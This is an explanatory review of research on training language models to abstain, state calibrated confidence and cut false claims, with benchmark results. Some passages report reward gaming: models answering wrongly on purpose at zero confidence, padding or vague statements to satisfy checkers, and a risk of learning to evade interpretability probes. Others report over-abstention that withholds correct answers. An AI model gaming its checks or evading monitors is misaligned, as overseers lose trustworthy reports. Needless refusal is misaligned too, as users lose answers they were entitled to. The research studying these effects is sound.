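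Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask for a number instead of a label. Their method is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and that outcome. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is:

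p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose 4 March has a 60% chance of being the chemist's birthday and 9 June has a 30% chance. Answering 4 March with 60% confidence averages 0.36 points, and answering 9 June with 30% confidence averages 0.09. Claiming 90% confidence in 4 March lowers its average to 0.27.

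Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of text. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the questions, which left the model uncertain much of the time. They then sorted its answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

| | Accuracy, similar questions | Gap | Accuracy, six other question sets | Gap |
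|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR made the model almost perfectly calibrated on familiar material, with very little loss of accuracy. On other subjects, such as trivia and science, it roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average. Confidence that inaccurate would be a poor guide to whether an obscure fact is true, and accepting only answers above a confidence threshold would still let many errors through.

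The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. With the squared gap alone, a model could get the top score by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that a milder version of this problem remains if the squared gap counts too heavily. With a weight of k, the average reward of a calibrated answer is p − kp(1 − p). For k = 2, this is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. For k up to 1, which includes RLCR, it is never negative.

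Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards and measured its accuracy on questions of the kind Damani and colleagues used, sorted by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared gap (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared gap | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

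With the two badly balanced rewards, the model lost the largest share of its right answers on the hardest questions. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of offering a solution. A developer could mistake this for well-judged caution, because the stated confidence is accurate. Accuracy on one set of difficult mathematics problems fell almost to zero with both rewards, while on an easier set the doubled penalty did no visible harm. Another reward cut accuracy on the easiest of the difficult mathematics problems from 53% to 33%, even though it passes Tan and colleagues' mathematical test.

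### Following a target stated in the prompt

A pharmacist can accept less risk of error than someone writing a pub quiz, so the two need different confidence targets. TruthRL fixes the target at 50% during training, and a developer who wants a different one has to train another model. Behavioural calibration, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, requires a single model to abstain more or less often depending on the target in the prompt.

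Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train this directly. They gave Qwen3-4B mathematics problems with a randomly chosen target t in each prompt, and penalized wrong answers according to that target. This didn't work. On AIME problems the model abstained about as often whatever the target was, and it abstained too often even at a target of zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

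They had more success asking the model for its confidence q and having software withhold the answer when q was below the target t. They rescaled the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention, which leaves the break-even point at t, and then averaged the reward over every target from 0 to 1. The software shows the answer at targets below q and withholds it at targets above q, so a right answer averages 2q − q² and a wrong one averages −q². RLCR gives the same rewards, so its squared-gap penalty is equivalent to scoring the model at every confidence target and averaging the results.

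Wu and colleagues tested their small model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 18 points, compared with 56 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1%. GPT-5 was far more accurate, at 68.0%, with a gap of 16 points. But the small model's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5. However, Wu and colleagues had trained their model for this and had only prompted GPT-5.

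They also trained a version that attaches a confidence to each step of a solution, so a reader can see which part is doubtful. The training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so they used the lowest confidence of any step as the confidence in the whole solution. With GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct, the gap fell from 46 points to 26.

The evidence from factual questions is weaker. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on the short factual questions in SimpleQA. It answered only 5.8% correctly, and its gap fell from 82 points before training to 46. They conclude that calibration is a skill that carries over to subjects the model knows little about, but the carry-over was not enough to be useful here. When the model abstained at any confidence below 50%, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions, whereas never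 answering would have been correct on 94%.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the experiment's failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group where half of the answers are wrong and half are abstentions, the rewards are −1 and 0 with a 50% target, and −9 and 0 with a 90% target. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the difference between the targets is lost. The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards. Groups containing right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would preserve the difference, but they were rare and became rarer during training.

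Leaving out the division restores the difference between targets, but penalties near a target of 100% become enormous and can outweigh everything else. In RLEC, He and colleagues multiply all the rewards at target t by (1 − t)ᵇ, which shrinks the penalties without changing when it is worthwhile to answer. They raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At a target of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer therefore falls from 9 points to 0.9, and the reward for a right answer falls from 1 point to 0.1. The model hardly distinguished between targets when they kept b at 1 throughout, and its abstention rate swung sharply when they kept b at 0.

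Two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion weights, were trained on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions with accompanying text, then tested on eight benchmarks. As the accuracy target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the smaller model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. The models trained with the earlier failed method and with TruthRL barely responded to the change in target. So a single model can learn to follow a target, although this one fell well short when the target was 90%.

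RLCR offers a demanding comparison, because software can apply any target to its stated confidence. In the table, the shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the target on average, in percentage points. The score gives 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%:

| | 4 billion weights: shortfall | Score | 30 billion weights: shortfall | Score |
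|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 4.9 | 0.167 | 4.5 | 0.195 |
| RLCR with a threshold | 9.0 | 0.235 | 2.5 | 0.236 |
| RLEC | 1.3 | 0.214 | 0.1 | 0.261 |

RLEC kept closer to the target at both sizes, but the smaller RLEC model scored lower than RLCR because it gave up more useful answers. RLEC also allows finer control. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 10 points, so a threshold of 72% had the same effect as one of 78%. RLEC's abstention rate on AIME problems changed gradually as the target moved in steps of one point.

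The models did poorly on obscure facts, which these averages don't show. On a corrected version of SimpleQA, both RLEC models scored below zero, and the larger one's shortfall was 36.8 points, almost the same as without any training to abstain. That implies roughly nine in ten of the answers it gave were wrong. He et al. suggest that confidence control can do little when a model lacks the knowledge. This explains why the larger model had so few right answers, but not why it kept answering when it could have scored zero by abstaining every time.

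Arora and colleagues trained their models to follow instructions about caution given in words instead of numbers, with five levels from always attempting an answer to being "quite careful". They then used AbstentionBench to test a model trained only on mathematics. The benchmark's questions cover subjects such as history and medicine, and are unanswerable or lack necessary information. The model scored 0.47 at a low level of caution and 0.68 at the highest, on a measure that combines abstaining when necessary with not abstaining needlessly. A version of Qwen3-4B with its developer's own post-training scored 0.59. Caution learned in mathematics carried over in this case, but noticing that a question lacks information is a different task from noticing that one doesn't know someone's birthday.

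### Does training beat a simple threshold?

Users can get some abstention from a model without retraining it, even if the model is closed, by asking for a confidence with each answer and ignoring answers below a threshold. Telling a model that it may say "I don't know" is less dependable. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about little-known subjects. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of them and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, while Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

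In their own prompt, Zong and colleagues request a confidence, list the points for each outcome and add general principles such as truthfulness and humility. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% likely to be right. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions, and 35.5% of its answers were wrong, down from 53.3% when it answered nearly everything. A simple confidence threshold, set so that the model answered the same number of questions, did slightly better, with 32.3% of answers wrong. Averaged over three models, however, the prompt was 28.7% better than the best threshold at directing abstentions to questions the model would have got wrong.

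*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) used one model, Qwen3-14B, to compare training with filtering answers by a probability threshold. The filter prompts the original model to judge whether its own answer is true, adjusts the resulting probability using 500 questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the probability is below the target. Four variants of reinforcement learning trained the model itself to abstain. A third approach left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy of it as a selector to judge whether each answer is correct.

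They scored every method with 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, at targets of 65% and 85%. The scores are points per 100 questions:

| | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong among answers | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, given the target | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 |
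| Adjusted confidence filter | 2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 |
| Trained selector | 4.25 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, reinforcement learning improved greatly on the original model but didn't beat the filter. The trained selector beat the filter, answering more questions with fewer errors. Its advantage held in all three training runs, whereas the results of reinforcement learning varied so much between runs that comparisons among its variants were inconclusive. The selector's three runs took under two hours on one machine, compared with almost 24 hours for twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

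This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. Each run used only 504 questions, while He and colleagues used 30,000. Terven and colleagues' reward was also the same as RLEC's with b fixed at 1, the setting at which He and colleagues' model hardly distinguished between targets. Terven and colleagues noticed part of the reason, which is that when every response in a group attempts an answer, changing the target lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels the change.

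Training a model to abstain does better in experiments that use more training. In Damani and colleagues' tests, RLCR was better calibrated than a separate model trained to judge the answers, with a gap of 3 points compared with 7 on familiar questions, and 21 compared with 24 on others. Arora and colleagues' models got more mathematics problems right than RLCR with a threshold, and fewer wrong. But RLCR is also trained, so those results show that learned abstention can beat learned confidence plus a threshold, not that it can beat a filter on an untrained model. In He and colleagues' larger model, the two approaches made about the same number of errors when they answered the same proportion of questions.

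For a developer with a small budget, a trained selector currently looks like the better choice. But it has to run alongside the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out. Abstention trained into the weights comes with every copy.

None of the methods scored better than always abstaining on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Terven and colleagues had trained and adjusted everything on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, the selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones reasonably well, but its probabilities were no longer accurate enough for the targets. Some of the apparent errors came from the grading, which accepted only answers that matched a reference list. One of the researchers checked 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 marked wrong were right. Correcting them raised the selector's score to −0.40, too close to zero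 to tell whether answering was better or worse than always abstaining. A developer who sets a threshold on one subject therefore needs questions with known answers from another subject before relying on the threshold there.

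## Can training reduce the false claims in the answers a model does give?

Abstaining works for a question with one short answer, but a biography may contain dozens of claims, and a model that refuses to write it because some are doubtful also withholds the correct ones. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several open-weight models to abstain and tested them on five sets of questions that call for long answers. On a 100-point score that combines accuracy with detail, Qwen3-8B fell from 65.6 to 30.2 and Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 24.2.

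Methods that deal with the errors inside an answer do better. In two experiments on models with about 8 billion parameters, they removed at least half of the false claims and few or none of the true ones.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Software can check a proof or run a program, but it has no comparable way to verify a biography. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe the procedure that most automatic checkers follow instead:

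1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each small enough to be simply true or false. A sentence giving the chemist's date of birth, birthplace and teacher becomes three claims.
2. Software searches the web or a document collection for evidence on each claim.
3. A language model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported.
4. A program counts the labels. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, and the number of supported claims measures detail.

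An unsupported claim may still be true, because the search may have missed the page that supports it. People could judge claims more reliably, but at about $4 per answer, that costs far too much for the many thousands of answers that training requires. VeriScore, a widely used automatic checker, took about two minutes per answer until Chen, Kulikov and their colleagues at Meta ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

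### Raising precision by saying less

Suppose a model writes a biography of the chemist with 20 claims, of which 12 are true. It could drop six of the false claims, or it could keep only the five claims it is surest of:

| | Claims | True claims | Precision | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.69 |
| Six false claims removed | 14 | 12 | 86% | 0.83 |
| Only the five safest claims | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.50 |

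The five-claim answer has the highest precision, although the reader has lost seven true facts. VeriScore counters this by combining precision P with a measure of detail, R:

score = 2PR/(P + R), where R is the number of true claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1

K, here 15, is the number of true claims a good answer to that kind of question should contain. The five-claim answer has an R of only 0.33, so it scores lower than the original.

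The weak point is K, because it is a single estimate for a whole set of questions. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) makes a related criticism, that claim checks score what a model says and ignore what a rich answer should contain. It proposes basing the reward on a checklist of expected information for each question. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a checklist, but limits it to verified facts that the original model already expresses. Training then needs no live web search, and the reward doesn't encourage the model to state facts it never learned.

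### Learning from pairs of answers

Researchers first used claim checks to build preference pairs. Tian and colleagues did this in 2023 and Lin and colleagues in 2024, according to the Meta team. The model answers a question several times, a checker scores the answers, and the researchers pair a more accurate answer with a less accurate one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favour the better answer by minimizing:

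loss = −log σ(β × (change for the better answer − change for the worse answer))

Each change is the logarithm of that answer's current probability minus its value when training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

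Accurate answers tend to be short because they leave out false claims, so a model trained on such pairs can learn just to write less. When the Meta team built its own pairs, it therefore kept only those whose answers differed by at most about 10% in length and by more than 10 percentage points in precision. The team first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the model's own most accurate answers, which raised average precision on six test sets from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. Training on 3,700 pairs then raised precision to 67.8% and supported claims per answer to 25.7.

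The answers had become worse in another way. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred them to the original model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

### Scoring answers as the model learns

DPO uses pairs collected once, before training. In online reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new answers, so the checker can respond to errors that appear as its behaviour changes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used this method with a reward that has three parts:

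reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total. The first part is approximately precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer useful and relevant. With the first part alone, the chemist's 14-claim biography scores 0.80 and the five-claim one 0.83, so the shorter one still scores higher. If μ is 0.1 and the judge prefers only the longer biography to the original, the longer one's score rises to 0.90 and the shorter one's stays at 0.83.

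The team trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, more weight on detail (λ = μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

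Rewarding detail as well as precision produced the best claim counts but the least popular answers. The model had learned to pad its answers with true but less relevant statements. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The relevance reward largely fixed this, and the team used the precision and relevance rewards for its main model. It made about half as many unsupported claims as the original model, and more claims that were supported. It was still unreliable about people, though its precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%.

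Reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and code doesn't seem to make models more accurate about facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7% in tests, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. The paper therefore proposes rewarding the model for each sentence of its reasoning that the evidence supports, as well as for a correct final answer.

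### One point for an answer without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. Software retrieves passages from web pages saved in advance, and a language model compares them with the whole answer. The answer gets 1 point if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Because the answer isn't split into claims, training is two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

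This binary reward seems to favor short answers. It would give the chemist's five-claim biography 1 point and the 14-claim version nothing, assuming the checker catches the errors. To counter this, training includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's. When the researchers set the penalty too low, the model produced brief, uninformative answers, and tripling it prevented this.

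Across two sets of long-answer questions, one training method reduced the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 53.4% for DPO and 40.6% for a VeriScore reward. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in false claims.

A judge's score for general helpfulness also barely changed with the binary reward, falling from 54.7 to 53.9, while the VeriScore reward lowered it to 42.2. This is weaker evidence against claim-level rewards than it seems, because the researchers describe their VeriScore reward without the relevance part that the Meta team found necessary. The researchers also stopped training whenever a general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which helped protect the model's other skills.

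The binary reward penalizes contradictions but not unsupported claims, so an invented detail about an obscure person can pass if no saved page addresses the matter. The researchers also dropped training questions for which they found fewer than three documents, so the model had little practice on the subjects where invented details are hardest to catch.

Luo and colleagues reran both kinds of reward and found smaller benefits. On VeriScore's combined measure, neither reward raised the score of Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B by as much as a point. Qwen3-14B gained one or two points and Llama-3.1-8B gained more than six. Luo's team was promoting a rival method, which may have affected the comparison, but the choice of measure also matters. A model that removes false claims and some true ones can improve its precision while its combined score stays the same.

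The researchers' own method, calibration-aware generation, trains a model to label which steps of its reasoning are reliable before it answers. To create the training data, they use VeriScore to check each step of the model's reasoning, and software labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps, without adding anything new. The researchers fine-tune the model on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers so that it learns to produce both by itself.

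This raised the combined score by 2.6 points for Qwen3-4B, 5.6 for Qwen3-14B and 10.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The models evidently used the labels, because their answers became shorter when the researchers switched the labels on reliable steps to unreliable. The Qwen models' final answers became less than half as long as before. The score may understate what readers lost, since R stops rising once an answer contains K true claims, and a model can drop any beyond that number without lowering R.

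### Reading the reward from inside the model

Web searches and a large checking model make these rewards expensive. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tried to get the same information with probes, which are small programs trained to detect one property in a model's activations.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B with a reward based partly on probe scores. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to label claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not, then trained probes to predict those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma received it in a separate prompt and had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward combined these scores with checks that the text was legible and on topic.

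Scoring the first 300 steps of training this way cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout. The probes were also better than Gemma's own written grades for choosing among its corrections. With 256 attempts per claim, choosing by probe resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the flagged claims.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of that reduction depends on software that runs alongside the model:

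- 10 points came from the trained model itself.
- 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful.
- 13 points came from the flagged claims that the model successfully retracted or corrected.

To reach the 58% reduction, the system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them. The untrained model reduced false claims by roughly 31% when the researchers gave it the monitoring probes and inserted its corrections. In the full system, the monitor caught 56% of the false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those.

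The model made almost as many checkable claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so the 10% improvement in the model itself doesn't come from saying less. Users of an open-weight release would get only this 10% improvement from the weights.

### Answering from retrieved documents

None of this training supplies facts that a model never learned. On biographies, Luo's method raised Qwen3-8B's combined score from 39.9 to 49.7, while giving the model retrieved documents without the method raised it to 84.4. However, a model may still invent an answer when the retrieved documents don't contain one.

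*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge whether the documents contain enough information, extract the key evidence, and then answer or abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies the same choice to search agents, which look for evidence over several rounds before they answer or report that they found too little. Developers usually reward these agents only for correct answers, which again encourages guessing.

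*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from TruthRL's three-valued reward, which scores all wrong answers the same and all abstentions the same. The researchers gave Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B five Wikipedia passages with each question. Many of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence above 80%, and it sometimes abstained on questions it usually got right when it did answer. CalibraRL adjusts the reward to account for both problems.

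Confidence here is the average probability that the model gave to each token of its answer, so the model doesn't have to state a number. If c is that confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for answering is:

2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

A wrong answer scores about −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.05 at 30%. Because no wrong answer scores above −1, the model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose, as it can under a pure calibration reward.

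The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the question. During training the model responds 32 times. Software counts the right and wrong answers, ignores the abstentions, and calculates q, the probability that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50%. It starts from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. Each abstention then earns 0.5 × (2q − 1), which lies between −0.5 and 0.5:

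| Other attempts | q | Reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 3 wrong | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 6 right, 18 wrong | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 3 right, 1 wrong | 0.19 | −0.31 |
| 18 right, 6 wrong | 0.01 | −0.49 |

The model was right a quarter of the time in both of the top rows, but abstaining earns more in the row with 24 attempts because 24 attempts are stronger evidence than four. Abstaining always scores above a wrong answer and below a right one.

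Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three question sets and tested it on new questions from the same set. These are the average percentages, worked out from their published scores:

| | Llama3-8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.9 | 30.7 | 36.5 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 25.4 |
| Reward for right answers only | 53.8 | 46.1 | 0.1 | 55.3 | 44.7 | 0.0 |
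| TruthRL | 42.2 | 20.3 | 37.5 | 38.3 | 22.9 | 38.8 |
| CalibraRL | 36.0 | 14.2 | 49.8 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 40.8 |

Qwen gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones when trained with CalibraRL than with TruthRL. Llama gave about six fewer right answers per hundred questions with CalibraRL, but also about six fewer wrong ones. This doesn't improve its score if a wrong answer loses one point, but it does if a wrong answer loses more. With a 3-point penalty, both Llama models would average below zero and would score higher by never answering.

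CalibraRL without its two adjustments is TruthRL. Llama's average precision was 64.6% with TruthRL, about 67% with either adjustment alone, and 68.7% with both, so the adjustments' effects overlap considerably. All runs used the same random seed, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

The models also remained overconfident. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several documents, the gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy fell only from 43 points to 35. Performance depended on which questions the models were trained on. A Llama model trained on the trivia set gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA.

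CalibraRL compares an answer with a reference answer, not with the retrieved passages. A model that ignores the passages and answers correctly from memory therefore gets full credit, and a reader who checks them may find nothing to confirm the answer. Zhao and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the model to extract its evidence. CalibraRL's answers were also at most 16 tokens long, and it leaves longer ones for future work.

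*KuaFu* (2026) applies a similar idea to open-ended answers, using a system that compresses long records of user behaviour and answers questions about them. The system's reward comes from a language model that checks each answer against the uncompressed record for fabrication, omissions, wrong dates and faulty reasoning. On 1,000 test questions, the fabrication rate fell from 33.5% to 4.5% and completeness stayed near 91.5%. The checker had the full record, which makes checking much easier than searching the web for evidence about an obscure chemist.

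Independent tests of trained abstention are less encouraging. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models that other groups had fine-tuned to abstain. All three abstained correctly more often than the models they came from, but attempted fewer of the answerable questions. For one of them, Abstain-R1, part of the change came from its special prompt, which had a similar effect on the untrained model. The test was somewhat unfair to these models, since Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved documents and the other two had learned to ignore their own knowledge, which the benchmark allows models to use.

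### Satisfying the checker

A checker only approximates the truth, so training on its scores also makes the answers it scores highly by mistake more common. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking as the trained reward rising while performance on the true objective falls, and notes that nearly every checker outside mathematics and code is a proxy. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites earlier findings that feedback from an evaluator who can't fully check a claim can even teach a model to mislead.

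How much this matters depends on the checker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak checker, the rate of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, regardless of model size. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With a strong checker, HealthBench scores were still improving when training ended.

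The factuality experiments show the same tendency in milder forms. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that models trained with VeriScore wrote vague, trivially true statements in addition to the padding about immigration law. When they rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, the model wrote more statements that were correct but less relevant. When they used a factuality rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the checker's bias towards certain styles. They argue that an all-or-nothing score is harder to exploit because a change of style earns no partial credit, although the short answers under a weak KL penalty show that it can still be exploited.

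Testing with a different checker from the one used in training gives some protection against mistaking such tricks for progress. Chen, Asai and colleagues used Qwen3-32B in training to check whole answers for contradictions, then tested with two OpenAI models that extracted single claims and looked for support. A model that had only learned the quirks of the training checker would be unlikely to do well on both checks. The Meta team also changed the checking models, but kept VeriScore's basic procedure and had no human validation.

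Another risk of Goodfire's method is that a model trained against a probe might learn to hide the signal the probe detects. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training, so the trained model could not raise its reward by changing its activations. After training, the probes selected corrections equally well using either model's activations. The researchers caution that a model could still learn to evade the probes with longer training. Their final evaluation used the same Gemini procedure that labelled the training data, so any systematic error in Gemini's judgement would affect both, and only their manual audits could reveal it.

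## How often do current open and closed models confabulate?

A model's measured confabulation rate depends so heavily on the test that a single figure means little. In 2025, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reported that about 1% of GPT-5-thinking's claims about well-documented concepts were false. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of 65% for the same model on questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model had no web search in either test.

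### Two measures from the same answers

The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each question has one short, exact answer that an expert might know. The models get no documents or search tools and are instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

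A second model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

Jackson and colleagues calculate two main figures from these grades:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

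The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all the questions it failed to get right. It is easy to mistake for the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The index runs from −100 to +100. It subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so it works like a test with a 50% confidence target.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions:

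| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 36 | 4 | 90% | 24 | 38% |
| Model B | 40 | 15 | 45 | 25% | 25 | 27% |

Model A's hallucination rate is more than three times model B's, but their indexes are almost the same. Someone who can check each answer would probably prefer A because it gets 20 more questions right, but someone who can't would be better off with B.

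A model can also achieve a very low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the index has a similar weakness. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), keeps both formulas but calls the index the "net score". Most models score lower than before because the company removed questions that had become too easy. Across 86 models, scores on the published and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that developers have raised their scores by training on the published questions.

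### Scores in late 2026

Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero in November 2025, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported soon afterwards that Google's model scored 13. By the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The questions are now harder, so the models have probably improved more than the rise in scores indicates.

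The published scores are enough to work out roughly how many questions out of 100 each model got right and wrong:

| | Right | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the list, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. If a wrong answer cost less than about half a point, Fable 5.1 would score higher. At a cost of 3 points, which corresponds to a confidence target of 75%, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. (This assumes that neither model would change how often it abstains, although a well-trained model should.)

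Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has the best net score. Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because otherwise its net score would have been among the top three. At the time of the article, few people could use Carbon because Google was releasing it first to selected cybersecurity defenders.

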